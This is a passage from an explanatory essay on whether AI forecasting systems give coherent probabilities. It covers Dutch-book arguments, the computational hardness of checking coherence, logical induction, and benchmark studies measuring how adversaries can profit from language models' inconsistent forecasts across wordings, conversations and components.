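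### More questions than anyone can test

Testers could add conjunctions to the benchmark, but the number of events someone could ask about grows extremely fast with the number of questions. Two unrelated yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of outcomes, called atoms. Any set of atoms is an event, such as "exactly one of A and B happens". This gives 2⁴ = 16 events, counting the impossible one and the certain one. In general, n unrelated questions have 2ⁿ atoms and 2^(2ⁿ) events.

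| Base questions | Pairs | Atoms | Different events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | a number with 309 digits |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | a number with 315,653 digits |

Most of these events would take pages to describe, but an adversary doesn't need them, because there are already too many short ones to test. Paleka and colleagues had 242 verified questions from forecasting websites, which can form 29,161 pairs and about 2.3 million triples, far more than the 200 combinations they kept for each type of check. Andrews and Sarkar could ask about all 14 non-trivial events for one stock on one day, but over four days their return ranges define 2²⁵⁶ events, so they had to select which to ask about. Each event can also be worded in many ways, and a different wording might get a different answer.

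A test set can be good even if it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Someone who has checked a calculator on a few hundred sums can reasonably trust it on others, because it uses the same method for all of them. Similarly, a forecaster that computed every answer from a single probability distribution would be coherent even on untested questions. Nothing guarantees this coherence for language models, which raises the question of how much computation such a guarantee would take.

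### How hard it is to check coherence

George Boole, according to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), first posed the problem of deciding whether a single distribution could produce the probabilities assigned to a set of logical statements. By de Finetti's theorem, such a distribution exists exactly when the probabilities, used as betting prices, don't allow a Dutch book. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that the problem is NP-complete.

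NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

A coherent list of m prices has a short proof that it is coherent. Even if the prices came from a distribution over all 2ⁿ atoms, some distribution that uses at most m + 1 atoms also produces them. Anyone can check this smaller distribution by adding up the weights of the atoms in each event and comparing the total with the event's price.

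Checking whether prices are coherent is hard even when every probability is 1. The prices are then coherent only if all the statements can be true together, and deciding this is satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that checking coherence stays hard even when each statement involves at most two basic events, a case in which satisfiability is easy. Their proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that connected points have different colours.

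Suppose a regulator has to assign one of three frequencies to each station. The forecaster gives each station a probability of 1/3 for each frequency, and is certain that no station will get two frequencies and that no neighbouring stations will share one. If a legal assignment exists, rotating the three frequencies produces two more, and giving each of the three assignments a weight of 1/3 yields the forecaster's probabilities. Conversely, if the probabilities are coherent, every outcome with positive weight must be a legal assignment. No neighbouring stations share a frequency in it, and every station has exactly one, because none has two and each station's three probabilities add to 1.

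These prices are coherent exactly when three frequencies are enough for all the stations. Each price looks sensible on its own, but whether they fit together depends on the whole map of stations, and no known method for checking this is always fast.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a fast method for statements about at most two events each, provided that the links between events never form a loop. But the problem remains NP-complete if the forecaster gives upper and lower limits instead of exact probabilities, as in *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022), so a gap between buying and selling prices doesn't simplify the check in general. If one constraint can combine several different conditional probabilities, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

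Until recently, many researchers would have said, based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that a complete check needs exponential time in the worst case. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, takes at least 2ᶜⁿ time for some positive c. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation.

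The new running times are still far from polynomial, and no one yet knows whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, which is the P versus NP question. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new approach will never beat the standard method for solving satisfiability problems in practice.

### What this means for a fast forecaster

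If P and NP differ, no fast program can correctly check every list of prices for coherence. A fast forecaster can still be coherent, as the dogmatist in the rain example is. A more useful design would store 1,000 scenarios, each of which settles every basic event, and answer any question with the fraction of scenarios in which the event happens. All its answers come from one distribution, so no combination of bets on them guarantees a profit.

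This design handles rare events poorly. An event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 is missing from 1,000 random scenarios about 90% of the time. The forecaster then gives it a probability of 0 and has no basis for saying what would happen if it occurred. It can also be hard to find even one scenario, as in the radio example, where each scenario has to be a legal assignment.

A forecaster could instead be required to give every logically possible statement a probability above 0. If it is also coherent, it gives 0 to every impossible statement, so its probability for a complicated statement would show whether that statement can be true. If the forecaster were fast, this would be a fast way to solve satisfiability. So unless P equals NP, a forecaster that accepts arbitrary logical combinations can't be both fast and exactly coherent while giving every possible statement a probability above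 0. Small errors can still lose little, since a price of 0.001 on an impossible event loses only 0.001 per unit of stake.

The adversary, like the forecaster, has limited computing power and may fail to find a Dutch book that exists. But the adversary writes the questions, so they can choose ones whose answers they already know. They might multiply two large primes in private, show the forecaster the product, and ask whether the smaller prime ends in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so 25% is a sensible answer. The adversary knows the digit, so they buy the bet if it is 3, sell it if it isn't, and cannot lose. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor a large enough number quickly, so a better forecaster could not easily avoid this loss.

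### Adversaries with limited means

Since complete coherence may be unachievable, researchers have defined weaker standards by limiting what the adversary can do. Dragonevskiy limits each set of bets to at most k related questions. A statement and its negation or paraphrase involve two questions, and a conjunction with its two parts involves three.

Dragonevskiy's ladder theorem shows that the most profit such an adversary can guarantee equals the largest distance from coherence within any single permitted group of up to k questions. The theorem also shows that this profit never falls as k increases, and that it reaches the full guaranteed profit when k equals the total number of questions. Finally, it shows that for any fixed k, a computer can check all the groups in polynomial time, because each requires only a small linear program.

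A polynomial-time check can still take a long time, because a list of 1,000 prices contains 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and more than eight trillion groups of five. Dragonevskiy reduces the work by considering only groups that fit a known rule of inference. A checker must then recognise which questions are related, which is much harder in free text than in questions built from templates.

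A forecaster that passes the check at one level can still lose a lot at the next. Suppose five towns around a lake are each about to vote yes or no on a merger, and the forecaster gives each of the five neighbouring pairs a probability of 0.90 of voting differently. Any four of these prices are coherent, so an adversary restricted to four of the questions could not exploit them. But a trip around the lake ends at the town where it began, so the vote must change an even number of times along the way, and at most four pairs can differ. An adversary who sells all five contracts for 4.50 therefore pays out at most 4.00 and keeps at least 0.50, or 0.10 per unit of stake.

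Dragonevskiy predicts from the theorem that training a model against an adversary at level k should make it more coherent on new questions at that level but not at the next. His experiments support this prediction for conjunctions but not for chains of comparisons.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) restricts the adversary's computing time instead. It describes a market that posts prices for mathematical statements every day while a slow process publishes theorems. A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders, with a running time on day n that is at most polynomial in n. At any point, the trader's holdings have a range of possible values, one for each assignment of true and false to the statements that the published theorems still allow. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without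 limit over time.

For example, a trader buys ten contracts on one statement at 0.20 each and ten on another at 0.30, for a total of 5. Later, the process publishes a theorem that at least one of the statements is true. The contracts are now worth at least 10, even if nobody ever proves either statement. A market that kept selling at those prices would lose without limit.

A market that no such trader can exploit is called a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm requires traders' orders to change smoothly as prices change. Without this restriction, a trader could exploit a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 0.50, because buying below 0.50 and selling at 0.50 or above would profit at every price. With smooth orders, a trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must neither buy nor sell at some price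 in between, and the market can settle there.

A logical inductor's prices converge to coherent limits. If some prices contradicted each other forever, a trader could profit from the difference repeatedly. The logical induction criterion also covers Dutch books of any size, including those that a check limited to k questions would miss.

The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing by any given date. It rules out unlimited gains, but a trader may still win a very large finite amount. Changing a market's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion, so a logical inductor could assign 50% to everything for its first thousand years. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

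A language model with fixed weights can't meet even this standard if its answers contain a Dutch book and it has to keep trading. It posts the same contradictory prices every day, so a trader who knows only that one Dutch book can repeat it forever.

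## Tests with fixed lists of consistency checks

### How accurate forecasters are, and on which questions

By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the usual test questions. Much of the evidence comes from *ForecastBench*, a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) used to compare language models with expert forecasters and the general public.

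In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Earlier that year, its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put the gap at 0.017 Brier points and projected that it would close around November. The comparison is slightly unreliable because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

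A separate tournament on Metaculus gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

Calibration results are worse, but also harder to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, which has 300 yes-or-no questions from the Kalshi prediction market. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 40%, the share of questions that resolved to "yes" (0.227 against 0.24). Claude Opus 4.5's probabilities still missed the observed frequencies by 12 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.2's missed by almost 40.

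That last figure probably reflects a misunderstanding. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and for its probability of "yes". GPT-5.2's accuracy scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times, yet it gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. It was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it had picked. The other three models' scores imply the same mismatch on roughly 100 to 160 questions each. If the probabilities are read this way, GPT-5.2 still looks overconfident, since 28% of its answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong, but the error is much smaller than the original figure.

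A program that posted such numbers as prices would buy "yes" at 0.90 on an event it considered 10% likely. An adversary could spot the fault by asking about the opposite event, which would also get 0.90. KalshiBench scores each question separately, so the fault shows up only as poor calibration.

The questions in these benchmarks mostly resemble those people already ask on forecasting sites. ForecastBench has "dataset" questions, which a program generates from templates and data series such as share prices, and "market" questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many market questions are really "dataset questions in market clothing", such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but its example is fair.

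Forecasters also see the current market price when they answer a market question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than this price and that none had reliably beaten it. A system that relies on the market price would not have one for a question an adversary has just invented, because no market for that question exists.

Neither benchmark's published results show how well models handle conjunctions or conditionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's July results are split into dataset and market questions, and Nel's are split by topics such as sports and politics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports second-hand that the institute tested conditionals about a year earlier and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke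 to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditionals, and they were working on a benchmark to measure this. Several forecasting companies already sell conditional forecasts.

### Four checks from 2023

Researchers can look for contradictions between a model's forecasts without waiting to see what happens. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this as a way to find mistakes in models whose answers nobody can grade. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the tester can't tell which.

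Besides chess engines and legal decisions, Fluri and colleagues tested the forecasts of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions with 1,220 variants. They used four consistency checks, meaning groups of logically related questions with a rule that the answers must obey:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation must add to 1 (175 pairs).
- Four wordings of one question must get the same probability (104 questions).
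- Forecasts for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 must move in the only possible direction. The number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, for example, can't fall (50 questions).
- Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both are the probability that A and B happen (51 pairs of events).

Each check had its own violation score between 0 and 1, and Fluri and colleagues called a violation "strong" if its score exceeded 0.2. The table gives the share of strong violations. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which they told GPT-4 to first write down the opposite question and then answer both together.

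| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the opposite question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 was far better than its predecessor on the simple checks but barely better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complex checks could keep exposing failures even as models improve. The comparison between checks is uneven, though, because their score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two products that should be equal. A gap of 0.04 therefore counts as a strong violation, while the probabilities in a negation pair have to add up to a number that differs from 1 by 0.20.

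An adversary can make a sure profit of 0.10 per unit staked on a negation pair that is exactly at the threshold. For Bayes' rule, the adversary can use called-off bets to build the contract "A and B" in two ways, then buy the cheaper version and sell the more expensive one. At the threshold, this earns between 0.01 and 0.02 per unit. The Bayes' rule test is therefore stricter, which accounts for some of the apparent weakness on conditionals.

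Random variation explains only a small part of the failures. When Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as when they varied the wording.

In the second experiment, asking GPT-4 to consider the opposite question removed most of its strong violations of the negation rule, but its answers to paraphrases became somewhat less consistent and its consistency with Bayes' rule didn't improve. Fluri and colleagues treat this as only weak evidence, but it fits the concern that a developer can fix the contradictions on a known list without fixing others.

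### Ten checks with one unit of measurement

Scores on different scales can't be added, so Paleka and colleagues replaced them with the guaranteed profit an adversary could make from a logarithmic market maker that started at the forecaster's prices. They also automated the whole test.

Their program starts with base questions, some from Metaculus and Manifold and some that a language model wrote from news articles. GPT-4o then turns these into groups. The questions in one group are whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy before 2028, and whether both will happen. Another call to a language model rejects groups whose questions don't have the intended logical relation. The program then asks the forecaster each question separately and computes the profit for each group.

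This table gives the ten rules and the share of groups that broke each one. The first two result columns cover OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on 200 groups from forecasting sites and 300 from news articles per check. The last column covers GPT-4o on questions about events up to 2028.

| Check | Rule | o1-mini, sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o, 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% | 49% |
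| Paraphrase | two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And | P(A and B) lies between its lower and upper limits | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | P(A or B) lies between the larger of P(A) and P(B) and their sum, capped at 1 | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 63% | 58% |
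| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% | 35% |

These results are from 2024, so we can learn little from them about the models people use now. They were striking at the time because o1-mini was one of the best reasoning models available, yet the adversary's average sure profit against it on news questions was 0.06, twice the profit against the smaller and cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

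### What counts as a failure

A group fails if the adversary's sure profit is at least 0.01. Paleka and colleagues chose this threshold to match a familiar mistake, giving the two main US parties a total probability of 110%. Probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation produce a profit of about 0.0102, just above the threshold. When probabilities are near zero, a much smaller gap is enough to fail. If a forecaster gives an event 1% in one wording and 4% in another, the profit is 0.0103.

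A forecaster can pass and still lose to an adversary. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.59 pass, with a profit of 0.008, but an adversary who can sell both contracts at those fixed prices keeps 0.045 per unit of stake. The cutoff suits a test that has to tolerate noisy answers, but it would be too loose for a program that trades.

The cutoff can also let through bad conditional probabilities when the condition is a rare event. In the earlier example, the forecaster's probability for B given a rare event A was nine times what its other probabilities implied. By the formula that Paleka and colleagues derive for this check, the adversary's profit is only 0.004, so the group passes comfortably.

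They also define a second, statistical score. A forecaster that ran 400 new simulations of the future for each question, and answered with the fraction in which the event happened, would be slightly inconsistent because of sampling error. The score measures how far a real forecaster's answers violate the consistency rule compared with this sampling error. Its cutoff is close to the profit score's for simple cases, but the statistical score is often stricter on conditionals. GPT-4o failed 89% of double conditionals by the statistical score and 65% by the profit score.

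### What the failures have in common

o1-mini's results on the negation and paraphrase checks are almost the same. A model that gives different probabilities to two wordings of the same question will also tend to fail negation checks, so the 58% failure rate on negation doesn't necessarily mean that o1-mini had much trouble with the word "not". An adversary could exploit such a model just by asking the same question twice in different words.

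Conditionals look like a separate problem in other models. On news questions, GPT-4o-mini failed 27% of paraphrase checks but 88% of conditional ones. The conditional questions themselves must have caused most of the difference. Noise adds up when a rule involves more answers, and the conditional rule involves three, one more than the paraphrase rule. But GPT-4o-mini failed only 38% of and-or checks, which involve four answers and also require an exact equality.

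The low failure rates on the "and" and "consequence" checks are less reassuring than they look, because both rules are inequalities, which a careless answer can easily satisfy. The conditional check requires an exact equality, so it can catch a poor estimate of the conjunction that the "and" check misses.

Some recorded failures may be faults in the questions. GPT-4o had to write detailed resolution criteria for every combined question, and Paleka and colleagues say that only the newest models could do this. If the criteria for "not A" leave out an unusual case, probabilities for A and "not A" that add to 0.97 may be sensible. The verification step removes some of these errors. An adversary has to be just as careful, because a bet that relies on A and "not A" being exact opposites isn't guaranteed to make money if the contracts leave some outcome uncovered.

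### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues hoped consistency could stand in for accuracy on questions that won't resolve for years. They compared the two across their forecasters, leaving out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Sites | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
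| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of twenty and comes from at most fifteen forecasters, several of which use the same model with different prompts. The negation check is fairly informative on one set of questions but misleading on the other. General ability may also explain much of the overall relation. The models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks.

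Even a perfect correlation between average consistency and accuracy would be of limited use against an adversary. A buyer could use it to choose the most accurate of several forecasters, but an adversary faces a single forecaster and chooses the questions. The operator could know that this forecaster is the most consistent of fifteen and still not know where its remaining contradictions are or how large the worst one is.

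### The question pairs that the test leaves out

The relevance filter matters more here than any of the scores. Paleka and colleagues applied it whenever they combined two or more base questions, which they did for seven of the ten checks. The other three, negation, paraphrase and consequence, start from a single question and don't need it.

The filter used a language model with instructions to think of reasons why someone might care about a combination, and then to rate it from 0 to 10. The instructions included an example of a sensible pair, Donald Trump winning the 2024 election and US growth exceeding 3.5% in 2025, because one might affect the other. The example of a bad pair was Trump winning and someone breaking the men's deadlift record. A score of 10 meant that the model could imagine seeing the question on Manifold or Metaculus. Because the program kept only the highest-rated combinations,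 the test favours typical questions by design.

The filter doesn't seem to have been very strict. One of the groups printed in the paper includes the question of whether the space industry will have revenues above $1 trillion, given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives. Still, the filter rejected nine in ten of the candidate combinations, and an adversary could use any of the rejected ones. Fluri and colleagues made a similar choice by hand for Bayes' rule, picking events that were neither independent nor linked by an obvious cause, to keep the conditional questions close to what a model would normally see.

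The failures these tests found are still real. An adversary can ask typical questions too, so a model that contradicts itself on half of them is exploitable without any strange ones. The filter weakens only the conclusion that a model is consistent. If a future model passes all 200 groups for a check, this will be good evidence about similar pairs of questions but much weaker evidence about the pairs the filter discarded.

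It is unclear whether models do worse on the discarded pairs. They might make more mistakes because odd combinations are rare in their training text. But the math is easy when events are unrelated. The probability of a deadlift record given a Trump win should equal the probability of a deadlift record, and the probability of both events should be the product of their separate probabilities. A model that follows these rules could be more consistent on odd pairs than on sensible ones, where it has to estimate how strongly the events are connected. Paleka and colleagues could have settled the question for their own models by running the discarded pairs through the same program, but they report no such test.

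Even with those pairs added, a fixed list would not cover everything an adversary could ask. The deadlift question is unusual only in its subject. An adversary could also choose a question with five nested conditions, a misleading background paragraph or a condition with a probability of one in a million, and none of the ten checks covers these. Paleka and colleagues themselves suggest having an adversarial program write the checks.

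### Later models on the same checks

Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 groups built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, as a test for later forecasters. Chandak, Goel and colleagues report the main later result in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They used about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit, and then 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, was more accurate and better calibrated than Qwen3-8B.

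This table compares the adversary's average sure profit against both versions with Paleka and colleagues' earlier result for GPT-4o. Lower is better.

| Check | GPT-4o (2024) | Qwen3-8B | OpenForecaster-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Paraphrase | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Consequence | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| And | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Or | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
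| And-or | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| But | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Conditional | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Double conditional | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Expected evidence | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| Average | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Training reduced the average violation by 15%. Violations fell by 75% on conjunctions, by 15% on conditionals, and hardly at all on double conditionals. The overall improvement was only 4% by the statistical score.

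Performance on the negation check got worse by almost half. An adversary would make a profit of 0.063 from a forecaster that gave an event a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.74. The model became more accurate, better calibrated and more consistent on average, but also easier to exploit with the simplest kind of Dutch book, which combines bets on an event and its negation.

Chandak and colleagues don't explain this, but the model may have learned to give low probabilities to everything. On open-ended questions its best guess is usually wrong, so the training rewards low probabilities. In one example, about which country would face a new US tariff, its probability for a wrong answer fell from 0.85 to 0.30 during training. If it also gave low probabilities on yes-or-no questions, it might assign too little to both an event and its negation. Low probabilities wouldn't hurt its score on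 the conjunction check, where the improvement was largest. This explanation predicts that the probabilities in negation pairs add up to less than 1, but the published averages don't show whether they do.

The systems that now lead ForecastBench seem to have no published scores on these checks. They also differ from the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, which were single models without a search tool. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. Paleka and colleagues wanted to include one system that looks up news, but it depended on services that had shut down.

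De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add to 100%. This is the impression of a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, not a measurement.

The 2028 questions will also become easier to answer consistently. Some are about events that have already happened, such as the 2026 midterm elections, and a model that knows the result can answer every version of the question with 0 or 1. The questions are public, so a developer could also train a model to answer them consistently. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of any future set secret.

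## Tests that split related questions across conversations, components and time

A language model's answer depends on its weights and on the text of the current conversation. If someone asks it for the probability of rain and then, in the same conversation, for the probability of a dry day, the model can subtract its first answer from 1. If the second question is asked in a new conversation, the first answer is not available, and the two probabilities will add up to 1 only if the model bases both on the same estimate of the chance of rain.

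An adversary looking for contradictions should therefore keep related questions apart. The easiest way is to open a new conversation for each one. An adversary can also target a system that sends parts of a problem to different models, or ask one question today and another after news arrives. Fluri and colleagues had already found a hint that separating questions matters, since GPT-4 broke the negation rule much less often when it answered a question and its opposite together.

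### Fourteen questions in fourteen conversations

Andrews and Sarkar ran their stock-return test on GPT-OSS-120B and 14 other models, with 14 questions on each of 100 occasions. They asked each question in its own conversation, and the prompt showed the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock. The mean guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.002 per unit of stake, the lowest of the fifteen. The highest was 0.199, against Mistral Small 3.2. A forecaster would lose that much on an event and its negation if it gave both a probability of about 0.70.

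The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar found a statistically clear difference in profit for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but in Brier score for only 32. This is partly because nobody can predict much about a stock's next daily return, so most of the Brier score is unavoidable. If returns followed a normal distribution with the same spread as before, a forecaster who knew this would expect to score about 0.205 on these 14 events. The gap of 0.019 between the best and worst scores could still reflect large errors, since errors of 14 percentage points on every question would be enough to produce it.

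The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Someone choosing between these models by Brier score would also have chosen well on coherence, but would not have learned from the scores that one model's guaranteed losses were a hundred times another's.

The test included several of 2026's leading models, among them Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar plot these models' results without giving the values, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, had the lowest mean incoherence, so the leading models were all at least as incoherent on average. This doesn't show that stronger models are generally less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar had picked GPT-OSS-120B for closer study because it looked unusually coherent in earlier trials, and the models ran with their providers' default reasoning settings, which may differ in how much reasoning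 they allow per answer.

### Questions that complete a sum

The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. In one, the prompt showed the histories of two stocks, and the model answered 14 questions about each and 16 about combinations, such as one stock falling sharply while the other rises slightly. Without the combinations, no question links the two stocks, so an adversary puts the whole stake on the stock about which the model's answers are less coherent. Adding the 16 combinations raised the adversary's mean profit by 0.0024, more than the entire mean profit in the one-stock test.

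Some of this increase might come from the number of questions rather than the links between them. Andrews and Sarkar checked this with sets of eight questions. Four asked which range the first stock's return would fall in, and four asked about combinations of the two stocks' ranges. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations covered every way one of the first stock's ranges could occur. For example, the probability that the first stock falls sharply must equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so while the second stock lands in each of its four ranges. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination involved a different range of the first stock, so no sum was complete. The mean profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days instead of two stocks. An adversary with a limited number of questions should therefore use them to complete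 a sum.

Mean profit was also higher on questions about the distant future. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, it was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day.

### What else is in the prompt

The text around a question also affects coherence. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person asking, most of which have no bearing on the stock. Most of the notes significantly raised the guaranteed profit, by as much as an order of magnitude. The largest increases came from a remark that the person felt really optimistic and from a self-confessed amateur's guess that the probability was around 70%. Even a mention that the person's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect.

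The same note accompanied all 14 questions, so the model could have responded to it coherently. An optimistic forecaster can coherently give large rises a higher probability and large falls a lower one. But a pull towards 70% on every answer would be incoherent, because an event and its opposite can't both have a probability of 70%. An adversary could instead attach an optimistic note to some questions and an anxious one to others.

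Useful information could also raise the profit. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot. Printing how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit, but telling the model to count these frequencies itself and then adjust the result by judgment raised it considerably. A likely explanation is that the printed frequencies gave the model the same starting point in every conversation, whereas the instructions made it count and adjust separately in each one.

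Random variation explains little of the profit. Asking each question five times and averaging the answers reduced the profit only modestly, because 95% of questions got the same answer all five times. An adversary can therefore look up the prices first and place the bets later.

### One conversation or many

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into a single prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, to about what rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also lowered the profit, but pairing less closely related events raised it. The reduction therefore comes from seeing the related questions together, not from answering several questions at once.

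In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) made the same comparison with questions about politics, economics, technology and society. They took 30 scenarios from ForecastBench, ten for each of three rules. Two of the rules were the paraphrase and consequence rules that Paleka and colleagues also used. The third required the probabilities of a complete set of rival outcomes to add up to 1.

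They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a scenario were asked in one conversation, the rate fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and to 1 scenario out of 30 for Gemma. These rates are rough because there were so few scenarios, and Gemini's true rate could easily be 2% or 25%. The rates also measure how often a Dutch book exists, not how much it earns. But the difference between the two settings is too large to be due to chance, and it matches the result on stock returns.

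Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no lasting shared representation that would keep separate conversations consistent with one another. They list several other recent audits of coherence, including Li and Sreedhar's *Outcome-free arbitrage audits and coherence repairs for LLM forecasters*, and note that earlier work had largely neglected to compare one conversation with many.

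A model's probabilities may be coherent within one conversation mostly because of arithmetic, since it can subtract its first answer from 1 to get the probability of the opposite outcome, even if the first answer was a poor one. This protects the model from exploitation only while related questions stay in the same conversation, and the person asking decides whether they do.

### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

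Some forecasting systems split questions among their own components. An agent, a program that uses language models to carry out a task, may have a planner that gives parts of a problem to several models and combines their answers. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies systems in which each component assigns probabilities to its own events and nobody adjusts the results. Its main theorem is that coherent components guarantee a coherent system exactly when no logical rule connects the events of different components.

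If no rule connects the components, any outcome of one component's events can occur with any outcome of another's, so treating the components as independent gives a single distribution that produces all the prices. Conversely, a rule that connects two components forbids some combination of outcomes that are each possible within their own component. If each component assigns probability 1 to its own part of that combination, each is coherent, but the system as a whole assigns probability 1 to something impossible. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so its practical importance depends on how far real components contradict each other.

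In Kotawala's most striking example, the question was which sector would produce the largest US stock market listing by an AI start-up in 2026. Four models each saw one sector as a separate yes-or-no question:

| Sector | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | 0.39 |
| Model laboratories | 0.73 |
| Applications | 0.67 |
| Other | 0.71 |
| Total | 2.50 |

Each answer is coherent by itself, as any single probability is, but only one sector can win. An adversary who sells a contract on each sector therefore takes in 2.50, pays out 1.00 and keeps 1.50, or about 0.37 per unit of stake. This group was the worst of the 100 that Kotawala tested this way, all of which were incoherent.

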